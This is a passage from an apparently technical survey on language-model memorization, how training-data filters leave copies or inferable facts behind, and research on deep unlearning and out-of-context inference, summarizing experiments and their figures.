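In Feldman's theory, a memorized example helps only with inputs from its own subpopulation. *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) shows that it can also help with inputs outside that subpopulation if the model can combine what it has memorized.

The theorem is about a linear model. Each input contains a few features, each feature has a weight, and the right answer is the sum of the weights plus some noise. Under the theorem's assumptions, most training inputs contain at most one rare feature. The inputs with only common features are enough to determine the common weights. If an input has one rare feature, subtracting the common weights from the answer leaves the rare feature's weight plus the noise, so the model can estimate that weight from one example. It can then handle an input that combines several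 rare features, even if no two of them appeared together in training. The expected squared error grows roughly in proportion to the number of rare features in the input and the variance of the noise.

Zhou and colleagues tested the idea on small neural networks that had to add the values of three images. Most of the images were handwritten digits. The training data also included ten characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten alphabets, each assigned a value from 0 to 9 and appearing in exactly one training example. The test inputs contained two of these characters together. Three networks that processed each image separately before combining the results had test losses between 0.14 and 0.18. Zhou and colleagues then trained them again with a strong penalty on large weights, which discourages memorization. The training loss was still at most about 0.05, but the test losses rose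 to between 0.64 and 2.87.

Each character's value was arbitrary and appeared in only one example. The experiment did not involve deleting examples, but a network retrained without that one could not learn the value and would fail on every sum that included the character. Deleting one example can therefore affect many kinds of input.

The result depended on the network's design. The successful networks were built to split up the problem in the right way. A fourth network, which mixed the three images together from its first layer, had a test loss of about 23 with or without the penalty. Zhou and colleagues also point out that memorizing can harm composition, for example when a rare feature is mislabelled.

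### How much of an example a model must store

In *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) prove that in some tasks an accurate model has to contain nearly everything about its singletons, including details that don't matter, even though memorizing a label could in principle take very little space. They measure this as the number of bits of information about the training data that someone could learn from the model if they already knew exactly how the data were generated.

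"When Is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?" describes a task in which each example is a list of $d$ yes-or-no features. Every subpopulation has a small set of features with fixed values, perhaps a few hundred out of 10,000, and the rest are random. A learner with many examples from a subpopulation could find the fixed features by checking which ones never change. If it has only one, it can't tell which features are fixed, so it has to keep most of the list to recognise the next member. When a constant fraction of the $n$ training examples are the only ones from their subpopulation, any near-optimal model has to contain on the order of $nd$ bits about the data, most of them irrelevant to the task. A learner that already knew the fixed features and their values could produce an equally accurate model that is far smaller.

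A second task is meant as a simplified version of language modelling. Each subpopulation has a hidden string of $d$ bits. A training example shows the beginning of the string, up to a random point, and the model later has to continue another piece of the same string, which may break off anywhere. It can't know which bit it will need, so it has to store them all. For one subpopulation without noise, a model whose error is within $\epsilon$ of the optimum must contain at least

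$$\frac{d+1}{2}\,(1 - h(2\epsilon))$$

bits about its example, where $h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$, which is near zero when $p$ is small. The average example is $(d+1)/2$ bits long. With $d = 1{,}000$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the model must contain about 430 of the roughly 500 bits.

These theorems don't show that anyone could extract the information. But in experiments on artificial data of the first kind, Brown and colleagues recovered on average more than 97 per cent of the singletons' bits just by querying simple trained classifiers.

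A model needs to memorize less when it has seen more similar examples. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, study learners that must recognise members of a group after seeing $n$ noisy versions of the same $d$-dimensional centre. An accurate model must contain on the order of $d/n$ bits of information about the particular examples, beyond what it knows about the group. Ignoring constants, for $d = 10{,}000$ that is 10,000 bits with one example and 1,000 with ten. In the version with yes-or-no features, the requirement falls almost to zero once $n$ passes roughly $\sqrt{d}\log d$, or about 900 examples, because the learner can then work out the centre itself. In the first task of Brown and colleagues, the requirement falls faster, about fourfold with each extra example.

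This is a theoretical reason to expect redundancy to reduce memorization. But it only concerns how little a learner needs to store, and a real network may store more.

### How far the theory applies to language models

Feldman's theorem is about fitting examples, and fitting one requires memorization only if the other data don't predict its label. The figure of 7 points assumes that the other data don't help at all. If they let a learner guess the labels of singletons correctly 80 per cent of the time, not memorizing the singletons would lower accuracy by only about 1.6 points. Models that are better at spotting general patterns therefore gain less from memorizing. But general patterns don't help to predict a phone number or an arbitrary name, so the theorem applies most fully to facts like these, and much less to content that a capable model could work out from other sources.

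The theorem is also about classification. Feldman and colleagues argue that it carries over to language models, since a language model chooses the next token from a fixed list, which makes it a kind of classifier. A language model also represents similar contexts by similar lists of numbers, so its contexts form clusters, many with only a few training examples. These similarities make the comparison reasonable, but they don't prove that the theorem applies. A text often has several acceptable continuations, so whether a model got an example right is less clear-cut than it is for a label. Brown and colleagues' proofs also assume that subpopulations are independent of one another, which they call a significant simplification for natural language. They expect weaker versions of their results to hold without this assumption.

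The theorem describes what a learner must do to be near-optimal, and language models may not be near-optimal. The news models that Zhang and colleagues trained memorized most of their documents only weakly, and a model that makes one pass over a huge dataset may fail to fit many of its singletons. In that case, the theorem implies that the model is losing accuracy on the tail, and that deleting a singleton would reduce its accuracy less than the formula suggests.

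The last assumption is that enough of the data comes from subpopulations with a frequency near $1/n$. Feldman shows that if every subpopulation is either much more common or much rarer than that, ignoring the singletons barely increases the model's error, however many there are. As the dataset grows, $1/n$ shrinks, so rarer subpopulations become the ones that matter most. Brown and colleagues note that with a fixed number of subpopulations, the singletons would eventually disappear. In text, though, new rare topics may keep appearing as developers collect more.

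The theorem also assumes that people will use the model on the same mix of inputs it trained on, so a subpopulation counts only in proportion to its frequency. This assumption fails when someone deliberately asks about a rare subject. For that person, an example that barely affects average accuracy may determine whether the model can answer.

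## Copies, paraphrases and fragments that remain after deletion

Feldman's theory is about examples that resemble nothing else in the training data. But much of what a language model learns appears in many documents, and the influence of each one alone poorly predicts the effect of deleting them all.

### Why influence does not add up

When either of two documents is enough to teach a fact, their influences add up to roughly zero, yet deleting both removes the fact. The sum can also overstate the effect of deleting a group. If a model has to encounter a fact $k$ times to learn it, and $n$ documents contain it, then deleting $g$ of them removes the fact only if $n - g < k$. With $k = 3$ and exactly three documents, deleting any one is enough, so each has an influence of 1 and the sum is 3, but the effect of deleting all three is only 1. If there is a fourth document, every influence drops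 to 0. Real learning is more gradual, but a document's influence still depends on what else is in the training set.

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, measured the effect of near-copies on a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. Their data consisted of 1,000 question-and-answer pairs that appeared once and 100 pairs that appeared in five versions: the original and four copies with one token of the answer changed. They trained 1,000 models, each on a random half of the data, and measured influence as how much training on a pair reduced the loss on that pair. The average reduction was 1.41 for unique pairs and only 0.50 for pairs with near-copies, even though the models reproduced the answers to the pairs with near-copies much more closely (an average overlap score of 0.36 out of 1, compared with 0.07). A smaller reduction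 would normally suggest weaker memorization, but here it mostly measures the value of one more copy, because only about one in 16 of the models that lacked one version of a pair also lacked the other four.

Deleting every document about a fact can harm a model's recall of common facts more than rare ones, the reverse of the usual pattern. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, tested this with trivia questions and C4, a large collection of web pages. They counted a page as relevant to a question if it mentioned both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence. They then sampled 100 questions with 1 to 10 relevant pages, 100 with 10 to 100, and so on, deleted all the relevant pages and retrained a model of 4.8 billion parameters. Accuracy fell sharply on questions with many relevant pages but hardly changed on those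 with few, because the original model could rarely answer those anyway.

The claim that deletion mainly removes rarely repeated content therefore does not hold when the forget set contains every document that teaches a fact. Kandpal and colleagues' filter was crude, though. It removed about 30 per cent of C4 to delete the answers to several hundred questions, and only a third of the matched documents in a hand-checked sample contained enough information to answer the question.

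### How often training text repeats

In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), Lee, Ippolito and colleagues searched several standard datasets for repeated text. About 3 per cent of the documents in C4 and 14 per cent of those in RealNews, a collection of news articles, were near-duplicates of others, compared with 0.4 per cent in Wikipedia. Exact repeats of at least 50 tokens made up 7 per cent of the tokens in C4 and 19 per cent in RealNews. Most groups of near-duplicates in C4 were pairs, but the largest had 250,933 members, and one 61-word sentence about wedding designs appeared 61,036 times.

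The creators of C4 and RealNews had already tried to remove duplicates, but they relied on exact matches. Many of the remaining copies were computer-generated pages, such as flight advertisements that differed only in the cities and dates. Lee and colleagues searched more carefully but missed some too. When Zhang and colleagues measured memorization on the cleaned version of C4, they still found near-duplicates among the documents with low memorization scores. The cleaning had little effect on the documents with high scores, as one would expect if those had few copies before it.

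These figures measure repeated wording, so they underestimate how often facts repeat. People who report the same fact independently rarely use the same 50 tokens. Kandpal and colleagues found that the facts in a standard set of trivia questions often had between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents in the Pile, an 825-gigabyte training collection.

### A filter that misses one mention in a hundred

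If a filter catches each mention of a fact with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ mentions survives is $1 - 0.99^n$. That chance is 1 per cent for a fact stated once and 63 per cent for one stated 100 times. A filter can therefore remove 99 per cent of the relevant text and still leave at least one mention of nearly every well-known fact.

A trace of a fact left after deletion may not be enough for a model to learn it. The table adds a minimum number of exposures needed for learning.

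| Mentions before filtering | Average number left | Chance that at least 1 is left | At least 10 | At least 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 1 | 63% | about 0% | about 0% |
| 1,000 | 10 | over 99.9% | 54% | about 0% |
| 10,000 | 100 | about 100% | about 100% | 51% |

If the model can learn a fact from one remaining mention, the filter usually fails on a fact with 100 mentions. If the model needs ten, the filter almost always succeeds on that fact and fails reliably only on facts with several thousand mentions.

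Real filters tend to miss related mentions together. If all 100 mentions are copies of one page, a filter will probably catch all of them or none. The chance that any survive is then only 1 per cent, but if any do, all 100 do. For a model that needs ten exposures, the risk that enough copies survive is one in 100, compared with less than one in ten million if misses were independent. Filters are also likely to miss whole categories of text, such as mentions in another language, so a filter with a low average error rate can still leave a large group of mentions in the data.

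Experiments with invented facts suggest that small models need many exposures to learn a fact. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) added such facts to the training data of models with 360 million parameters. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose quickly over the first 300 or so exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. Bordt and Pawelczyk put test questions with their answers into the training data of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Four exposures raised accuracy on the questions by about one percentage point, and 144 exposures raised it by 19 points.

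The spacing between mentions of a fact also matters, because models forget between exposures. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) proposes a "learnability threshold", the longest interval between mentions at which a model still retains some of what it gained from one when it reaches the next. A fact with 1,000 evenly spaced mentions in 210 billion tokens comes up every 210 million tokens. If a filter removes 99 per cent of those mentions, the fact comes up every 21 billion tokens, and the model may forget each mention before it reaches the next.

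However, no single number of remaining documents is safe for every fact and model. The models in *LMEnt* (2025), a set of tools for tracing knowledge back to training data, learned some facts that were mentioned only one to ten times and forgot others that were mentioned more than 1,000 times. The threshold also depends on model size, and *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports that this relationship follows a power law. Kandpal and colleagues found that BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about a quarter of trivia questions that had around ten relevant documents in its training data. A developer who tests a filter on a small model could therefore conclude that the remaining text is harmless, even though a larger model would learn from it.

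Altered copies of a text add to a model's memorization of it, but less than exact copies do. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) planted sequences in training data and measured how well an observer could tell from the model which ones it had trained on, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.90 for ten exact copies and 0.59 for one. Ten copies with about a third of the tokens replaced scored 0.68, higher than one exact copy.

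### Retraining without the recited passages

The experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which a retrained model still recited about 40 per cent of the deleted passages, shows how much the effect of deletion depends on the filter. They trained four models with the same design as GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on the same 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. The models ranged from about 300 million to 2.8 billion parameters. When tested on the opening of every training document, the smallest model could recite about 77,000 passages and the largest about 176,000.

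Before retraining, they deleted these passages with filters of different strictness. The weakest deleted a passage only where all 50 tokens matched. Stricter filters deleted any 50-token stretch of training text that shared a run of 20, 10 or 5 tokens with one of the passages.

| Length of match that triggers deletion | Training tokens kept | Passages still completed, smallest model | Passages still completed, largest model |
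|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens (exact) | 99.95% | 47.9% | 40.7% |
| 20 tokens | 99.4% | 9.8% | 8.7% |
| 10 tokens | 98.4% | 4.0% | 2.5% |
| 5 tokens | 69% | 1.8% | 1.0% |

Going from exact matches to 20-token matches removed about four-fifths of the surviving passages while deleting only about half a per cent more of the data. The 5-token filter deleted far more, almost a third of the training text, and losing that much text may itself have made the new models worse at completing passages.

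Under the exact filter, the models could still recite part of the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution, because other pages quoted it with small differences in wording or punctuation. Under the strictest filter, most of the sequences the model could still recite were predictable, such as the alphabet, the ten times table and lists of US state abbreviations. It could also recite a list of the first American presidents with their years in office. Nobody could guess those years from a pattern, so the model presumably learned them from pages that gave the same facts in a different layout.

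Liu and colleagues found no "creative generalization", meaning completions that went beyond reconstructing nearby text or continuing a recognisable pattern. They searched the training data for text similar to six randomly chosen surviving passages and found near-duplicates every time. The search took too much computation to run on more. They also used three rougher indicators, such as whether a model trained on different data could complete the same passage. All three suggested that simple patterns made up more of the surviving passages as the filter got stricter. None of them is conclusive. For example, a famous quotation is likely to be in both models' training data.

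The results support the claim that content survives deletion when other documents repeat it. They also show that much apparent generalization results from incomplete deletion. Most of the passages behind the 40 per cent figure disappeared once the filter caught looser copies, so that figure alone overstates how often models reconstruct text they never trained on. Developers can therefore delete redundant content if they can find the copies.

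However, the experiment could hardly have detected generalization in which a model infers a fact from other sources. Such a model will usually state the fact in different words and fail a test that requires 25 exact tokens. Liu and colleagues also chose passages that a model could recite, rather than sampling text at random, so their selection favours text with many copies.

Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated the exact-match experiment with their own modified version of OLMo-2-1B, a model whose training data is public. They removed every exact occurrence of 1,000 passages that the original model could recite, put other text in their place and retrained the model. The retrained model still completed 74.4 per cent of the passages. This is higher than Liu and colleagues' 40 per cent, probably because many of the passages the original model could recite were software licences and other boilerplate,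 which exist in many slightly different versions. Bordt and Pawelczyk did not try a stricter filter.

Copies can also be too broken up for any such filter to find. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues took recent texts of about 250 tokens and made up to 2,000 damaged versions of each, in some cases replacing half the tokens with random ones. A model fine-tuned on these versions could recite the original, although it had never trained on an intact copy. Even a 500-million-parameter model could do this. Fine-tuning on short overlapping chunks of the text mostly failed to produce the same result. The researchers constructed these versions deliberately, and the naturally occurring near-copies left after deletion in the main experiment were much closer to the deleted text.

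Developers already run filters of this kind to keep test questions out of training data. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) surveyed what seven major developers disclosed about their filters and found that every method they named matched strings of text, typically runs of 10 to 20 tokens. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the model could still recite between 2 and 10 per cent of passages after filtering of that strength, and string matching can't detect a paraphrase or a translation. Newer filters can detect both. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia compared texts by meaning as well as wording and had a language model check each suspected match. This removed 20,671 samples, about 0.09 per cent of the data for the later stages of training. Those samples matched 6 per cent of the test questions. Such a filter needs a list of the exact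 questions to look for, but someone who wants to delete a subject may not be able to list every fact in it.

### How GPT-2 learned some French

Fragments can teach skills as well as facts. OpenAI trained GPT-2, released in 2019, on 40 gigabytes of web pages after removing those that were not in English. To the developers' surprise, the model could still translate a little. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues gave it a few example pairs of English and French sentences and then asked for new translations. They scored these with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-2 scored 5 from English into French, slightly worse than replacing each word using an automatically built dictionary. It scored 11.5 from French into English, compared with 33.5 for the best system at the time that had learned without translated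 examples.

A language detector found about 10 megabytes of French in the training data, which is 0.025 per cent of the total and about 500 times less than researchers normally used for this kind of translation. Some of it was unusually instructive, because English pages often quote a French phrase and then explain it. One page gave a politician's remark in French, followed by "which translates as" and the English version. A filter that removes whole foreign-language pages leaves sentences like these in the data.

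In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) use this case to argue that models can learn capabilities from short runs of tokens inside otherwise harmless documents, which is one reason they filter tokens instead of documents. The example is suggestive but not conclusive, because nobody retrained GPT-2 without the French fragments. Some of its translation score may have come from words that English and French share. Radford and colleagues attribute the higher score for translating into English to the model's strong command of English.

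Later studies support this explanation. *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models* (Blevins and Zettlemoyer, 2022) found that supposedly English datasets can contain hundreds of millions of foreign-language tokens, even when these are less than 1 per cent of the text. That share is small enough to be within the error rate of good language classifiers. Models did better in a language when they had trained on more text in it. *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (2023) counted more than 30 million translation pairs in the training data of PaLM, a much larger Google model, and found that such text partly explained how well smaller models could translate.

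*The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports a deletion experiment on models trained on several languages. Removing documents that mix two languages lowered translation scores by 56 per cent, while accuracy on questions across languages fell by less than 10 per cent and performance on understanding and reasoning tasks barely changed. Translation therefore relied much more heavily on the mixed documents than the other abilities tested did.

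### How to tell leftovers from generalization

A retrained model may still answer a question because it trained on a copy that the filter missed, or because it deduced the answer from other facts. Better filtering can remove a leftover copy, but to prevent the deduction, a developer would have to delete the facts it starts from.

Tightening the filter and retraining, as Liu and colleagues did, can help show whether a model is relying on remaining copies or generalizing. If accuracy keeps falling as the filter catches looser copies, the model was relying on copies that the earlier filter missed. If accuracy stops falling, the model may be generalizing, or it may be relying on translations or other copies that the filter can't recognise at any setting. Stricter filters also delete more unrelated text, so the comparison needs another model trained after deleting the same amount of text at random.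 Otherwise a general decline in quality could look like successful removal.

Influence scores can help locate copies that remain after deletion. Meeus and colleagues compared the largest influence on each training example with the second largest. The largest was about nine times the second for unique records, but only 1.3 times for records with near-copies. In the same test on the photographs in CIFAR-10, those with the lowest ratios had near-duplicates. If a model still gives an answer after deletion, a few retained documents with large influence on that answer would point to leftover copies. Influence spread thinly over thousands of documents is harder to interpret, because it could come from generalization or from thousands of copies, each redundant given the others. To separate these cases, a researcher would have to group similar documents and delete each group as a whole.

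Invented facts are a cleaner control. Bordt and Pawelczyk added texts about fictional entities to their training data, paraphrased each up to 10,000 times, and asked questions so specific that a model trained without those texts would almost certainly fail. A researcher could plant such facts at several frequencies, filter all the training data and retrain. Any planted fact that the new model can still recall must have come from text the filter missed, since nothing else in the data implies it. If the model recalls real facts of similar frequency and wording much more often than planted ones, it probably learned them from something other than missed text.

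## Facts that can be inferred from what remains

Some facts survive deletion even though no remaining document states them in any wording, because they follow from facts that remain. For example, if one document names Xavier as Camila's husband and another names him as Wyatt's father, a reader can infer that Wyatt is Camila's child, assuming Wyatt is not her stepchild.

### Deep unlearning

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, use the term "deep unlearning" for removal that also blocks such deductions. Their definition starts from the set of facts $K$ that a model knows and a fixed list of rules for deriving facts from other facts. The deductive closure $\Omega(K)$ contains $K$ and everything that the rules yield from it, in any number of steps. A method that removes the facts $U$ deeply unlearns a target fact $k$ if

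$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U).$$

Suppose that a model knows the target, "Camila's child is Wyatt", and five other facts about the family, to which this example adds a sister called Zoe. With three of the paper's rules, the five facts give three routes to the target:

| Rule | Facts it needs |
|---|---|
| A mother's child is her child | Wyatt's mother is Camila |
| A husband's child is also his wife's | Camila's husband is Xavier; Wyatt's father is Xavier |
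| A child's sibling is also her child | Camila's child is Zoe; Wyatt's sister is Zoe |

To block every route, a developer has to remove three facts besides the target: the fact about Wyatt's mother, one of the two facts about Xavier and one of the two about Zoe. There are four ways to choose these three facts. Wu and colleagues call each choice a minimal deep unlearning set, meaning that putting back any one fact would make the target derivable again.

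Deletions that worked before can fail if one more harmless fact remains. For example, if the developer removed "Wyatt's father is Xavier" and "Camila's child is Zoe" but "Zoe's father is Xavier" remains, Camila's marriage to Xavier implies that Zoe is her child. Since Zoe is Wyatt's sister, the target fact can still be inferred.

Deep unlearning requires more than matching a retrained model, because a retrained model may still have learned all five other facts. To achieve it by retraining, the developer would have to add the documents that state the further facts to the forget set.

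The test's outcome also depends on which rules it includes. The people in Wu and colleagues' data normally have their father's surname, so a model that no longer knows who Wyatt Ross's father is could still guess Xavier Ross. The rules cover only family relationships, so the test would miss that guess.

### The cost of cutting every route

Wu and colleagues generated 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people, with 48 rules linking the relationships. They fine-tuned four models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on these facts, then tried to remove 55 of them, one at a time, with four approximate unlearning methods. Recall was the share of a minimal set that the method removed, using the set it came closest to removing completely. Accuracy was the share of the other facts that the model still knew.

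No method reached 0.8 on both recall and accuracy. The best result came from applying gradient ascent, which increases the model's loss on the target, to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. With recall of at least 0.8, accuracy was 0.77, so the model lost roughly 160 of the 700 facts when one was properly removed. Accuracy fell more for family relationships than for birthplaces and jobs. When Wu and colleagues only required the model to forget the target itself, gradient ascent succeeded with little other damage. The difference is partly because a target's minimal set sometimes contained more than ten facts.

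In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) took 200 facts that a model knew, applied an unlearning method, and collected the related facts that the model still affirmed with some confidence. Because inferences about the real world rarely follow strict rules, they used a separate language model to judge, on a scale from 0 to 5, how strongly these remaining facts supported the fact the model was meant to unlearn. In most settings, the measured effectiveness of unlearning was at least 20 per cent lower than when they asked only about that fact.

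In one case, the model's confidence that B+H Architects had created Brookfield Place in Toronto fell too low to count as knowledge. But the model still affirmed that the firm was known for Brookfield Office Properties, and that this company owned Brookfield Place. The judge inferred the target fact from these two, which make it likely but don't prove it.

More thorough methods did more damage to neighbouring facts. When Wei and colleagues tested methods on a Llama 3 model, the most effective one scored 0.90 out of 1 for effectiveness but left answers unchanged on only about 18 per cent of the neighbouring facts that had no part in inferring the targets.

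Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, try to limit this damage by removing only enough supporting facts to break every route. They treat facts as links in a graph, so one route from Ron to his sister Ginny in the Harry Potter books goes through their father Arthur. Each link's weight is the model's confidence in that fact, a rough stand-in for the value of keeping it. A minimum cut is the set of links with the lowest total weight whose removal leaves no route from start to end. If two routes share a link with weight 0.9 and each also has its own link with weight 0.6, cutting the shared link removes less weight than cutting the two separate ones, which total 1.2.

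Wang and colleagues find the routes by asking the model for related facts and by reading names from its internal activity that don't appear in its answers. They tested the method on two open models, using 100 Harry Potter facts for each, and combined it with five ways of adjusting the weights. The table gives the results for one of these, which lowers the probability of unwanted answers while training on facts to be kept. The forgetting score, which has a maximum of 1, measures how far the model's confidence in the supporting routes has fallen.

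| Model | Facts removed | Forgetting score | Nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets only | 0.56 | 95% |
| | Targets and minimum cut | 0.88 | 89% |
| | Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.95 | 61% |
| Gemma4-31B | Targets only | 0.39 | 93% |
| | Targets and minimum cut | 0.58 | 84% |
| | Targets and all supporting facts found | 1.00 | 20% |

The minimum cut preserves much more harmless knowledge than removing every supporting fact, but on Gemma it leaves many routes fairly strong. The method can only cut routes that its search finds. On Gemma the search found 1,376 valid routes, while a search of a reference graph built from the books found 2,794. Forgetting on Qwen also weakened as the number of targets grew, with the average score falling from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.73 for 200.

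A high forgetting score can be misleading. When Wang and colleagues used gradient ascent to remove all the supporting facts from Gemma, the forgetting score was a perfect 1.00, but the model's reasoning score fell to zero and every nearby answer changed. The forgetting score also tests only whether the model has lost confidence in the facts along the known routes, not whether it can still infer the target.

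### Well-connected facts

Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, found that whether a fact is harder to remove when many routes lead to it depends on the unlearning method. They measured how closely the names in a question were connected to the central figures in a network of people and things mentioned together, a property they call entanglement. They tested four models of 2.7 to 13 billion parameters with questions about Harry Potter and US senators.

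Before unlearning, the models answered the more entangled questions better, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.51. One unlearning method trains the model to give generic answers in place of the real ones. It weakened the correlations to between 0.16 and 0.33, so well-connected facts were still the most likely to leak. The other method, which combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing unrelated outputs, reversed the correlations to between −0.14 and −0.25, so well-connected facts became the most likely to disappear. Shah and colleagues suggest that well-connected facts share weights with many other unwanted facts, so gradient ascent damages those weights repeatedly.

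These correlations are modest, and even the strongest one after unlearning accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in what leaks. The entanglement score also rises when a question names more well-connected people, which gives the model more clues. Neither method reproduces a retrained model, so the reversal is better evidence of how the two methods alter weights than of what can be inferred from the retained data.

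### Retraining without the sentences that pair two names

A more direct test is to delete the statements of a fact and train again. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, did this with small GPT-2-type models, one pair trained on Wikipedia and another on a collection of openly licensed text. For each fact the original model had learned, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, they removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both names. If either name appeared fewer than 30,000 times in the whole collection, they removed every sentence containing it.

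Accuracy fell by only 3.2 percentage points on Wikipedia, from 20.5 to 17.3 per cent of 3,221 facts, and by 3.7 points on the other collection. Many more individual answers changed than these net losses suggest. On Wikipedia, the retrained model lost 261 of the roughly 660 facts the original knew, or about 40 per cent, but it got about 160 right that the original had got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that removing Warsaw, for example, stopped it from competing with Prague as an answer about the Czech Republic.

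About 60 per cent of the known facts survived, but the model may not have deduced them. The questions were multiple-choice, and a model can do well by favouring common answers. The filter may also have missed nicknames and unusual spellings. Each model came from a single training run, so some of the turnover may be chance. *Rewriting History* (2025) suggests that documents without both names help to teach a fact, though earlier batches of training data may have contained both names together.

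The evidence of inference is better for grammar. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) filtered out sentences that directly showed a grammatical pattern, then identified the 60,000 remaining sentences with the most influence on it. For all 15 patterns tested, retraining without these sentences lowered accuracy more than retraining without a matched random group. The models had therefore learned the patterns partly from sentences that did not directly show them. But grammar appears in every sentence, and most facts have far less indirect evidence.

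### Patterns spread over thousands of documents

In the family example, only two or three facts settle the answer. In inductive inference, the model must find a pattern across many documents, none of which reveals the answer on its own. Researchers call this inductive out-of-context reasoning when the model does it during training and can use the result without any of the evidence in its prompt. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi et al., 2024) studied it because a model might infer a censored fact this way.

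The best-known experiment in "Connecting the Dots" fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on distances and directions between known cities and hidden cities with code names such as "City 50337". The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres from the hidden city, so the model couldn't just name a close neighbour. Each model trained on about 5,000 slightly noisy examples for each of five hidden cities, though three exact distances are usually enough to fix a point on the globe. None of the examples named the hidden city or its country.

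Treutlein and colleagues then asked the models what City 50337 was (Paris), with no distances in the prompt. Across the five cities, the models named the city correctly 56 per cent of the time on average. They could also combine a city's identity with other knowledge. On multiple-choice questions about local food, where the wrong answers were dishes from neighbouring countries, they gave the right dish an average probability of 57 per cent.

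Other models were trained on the inputs and outputs of 19 unnamed arithmetic functions. They could write correct definitions for most of the simple ones, such as adding 14, but had trouble with functions that both multiply and add. In another task, Treutlein and colleagues trained models on individual coin flips and tested whether they could tell a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time from one that lands heads 80 per cent of the time. Telling them apart with 90 per cent confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models often stated the wrong figure, but the probabilities they gave to the two answers identified the right coin for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models.

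Performance was poor when the structure was more complicated. In one task, each training document used one of two functions, without naming it or indicating that there were two. GPT-3.5 identified the pair more often than chance, but not reliably. GPT-4, the larger model, did better on all four tasks on which both models were tested.

Abductive inference looks for the best explanation of an observation. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) trained models on descriptions of three invented chatbots, without any examples of their conversations. One chatbot, Pangolin, always replied in German. Another gave wrong yes-or-no answers, and the third used words beginning with vowels. They then put sample replies in the prompt as if the model had written them, and asked the model its name. After one or more German replies, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84 per cent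 of the time, compared with 49 per cent with no German replies. It failed to identify the other two chatbots, and the smaller GPT-4o mini identified none.

The descriptions did help GPT-4o learn one of the other behaviours. Imran and colleagues trained it on replies with a steadily rising share of words beginning with vowels. After four rounds, half the words in its replies began with vowels, while a model that had never trained on the descriptions took seven rounds to get that far.

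*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026) tests which facts can support new inferences. Mehri and Schütze gave arbitrary labels to groups that models already knew, such as "crab" for places in Europe. They fine-tuned eleven open models of 2 to 27 billion parameters on some members of each group, such as Paris, without stating the rule, and then asked about others, such as Munich. Across 70 kinds of fact, success correlated strongly (0.87 to 0.92) with whether a simple linear formula could recover the original answer, here "Europe", from the model's internal representation of the name. Whether the model could state the original fact was a weaker predictor.

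Minimum cuts may delete harmless knowledge unnecessarily, because they assume that a fact supports an inference whenever the model is confident of that fact. Some facts that a model can recite may contribute little to what it infers in training.

None of these experiments shows a model inferring an expert-level hazardous fact from ordinary pretraining text. The researchers built the training data around a few hidden answers and supplied hundreds or thousands of examples for most of them. In ordinary text, evidence for a specialist fact would be much sparser, mixed with irrelevant material and partly wrong. Treutlein and colleagues thought 2024 models were unlikely to make safety-relevant inferences of this kind. That judgement concerned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are far weaker than current models, so it is weak evidence about what is possible now. Pretraining data are also much more varied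 than these small datasets, and Treutlein and colleagues note that this variety could make inference easier.

### Inferred when asked, or already in the weights

When a model outputs a deleted fact, it may have inferred the fact while generating its answer, using other facts it learned in training. Or training may already have stored the conclusion in its weights.

For the hidden cities, the second explanation is more likely. Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the training examples in the prompt of an ordinary GPT-3.5 and asked the same questions without letting it write out any reasoning, and it essentially failed. If the model could not infer the city from distances in its prompt, it probably could not do so by silently recalling them either. The comparison isn't exact, though, because the fine-tuned models had far more examples.

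In the family example, it seems more likely that the model infers the answer when asked. According to Imran and colleagues' review of earlier work, models can draw conclusions from facts in their training data but struggle to chain several together unless those facts are in the prompt. A model that is free to write can get around this by writing down who Camila's husband is and who Wyatt's father is, then combining the two facts.

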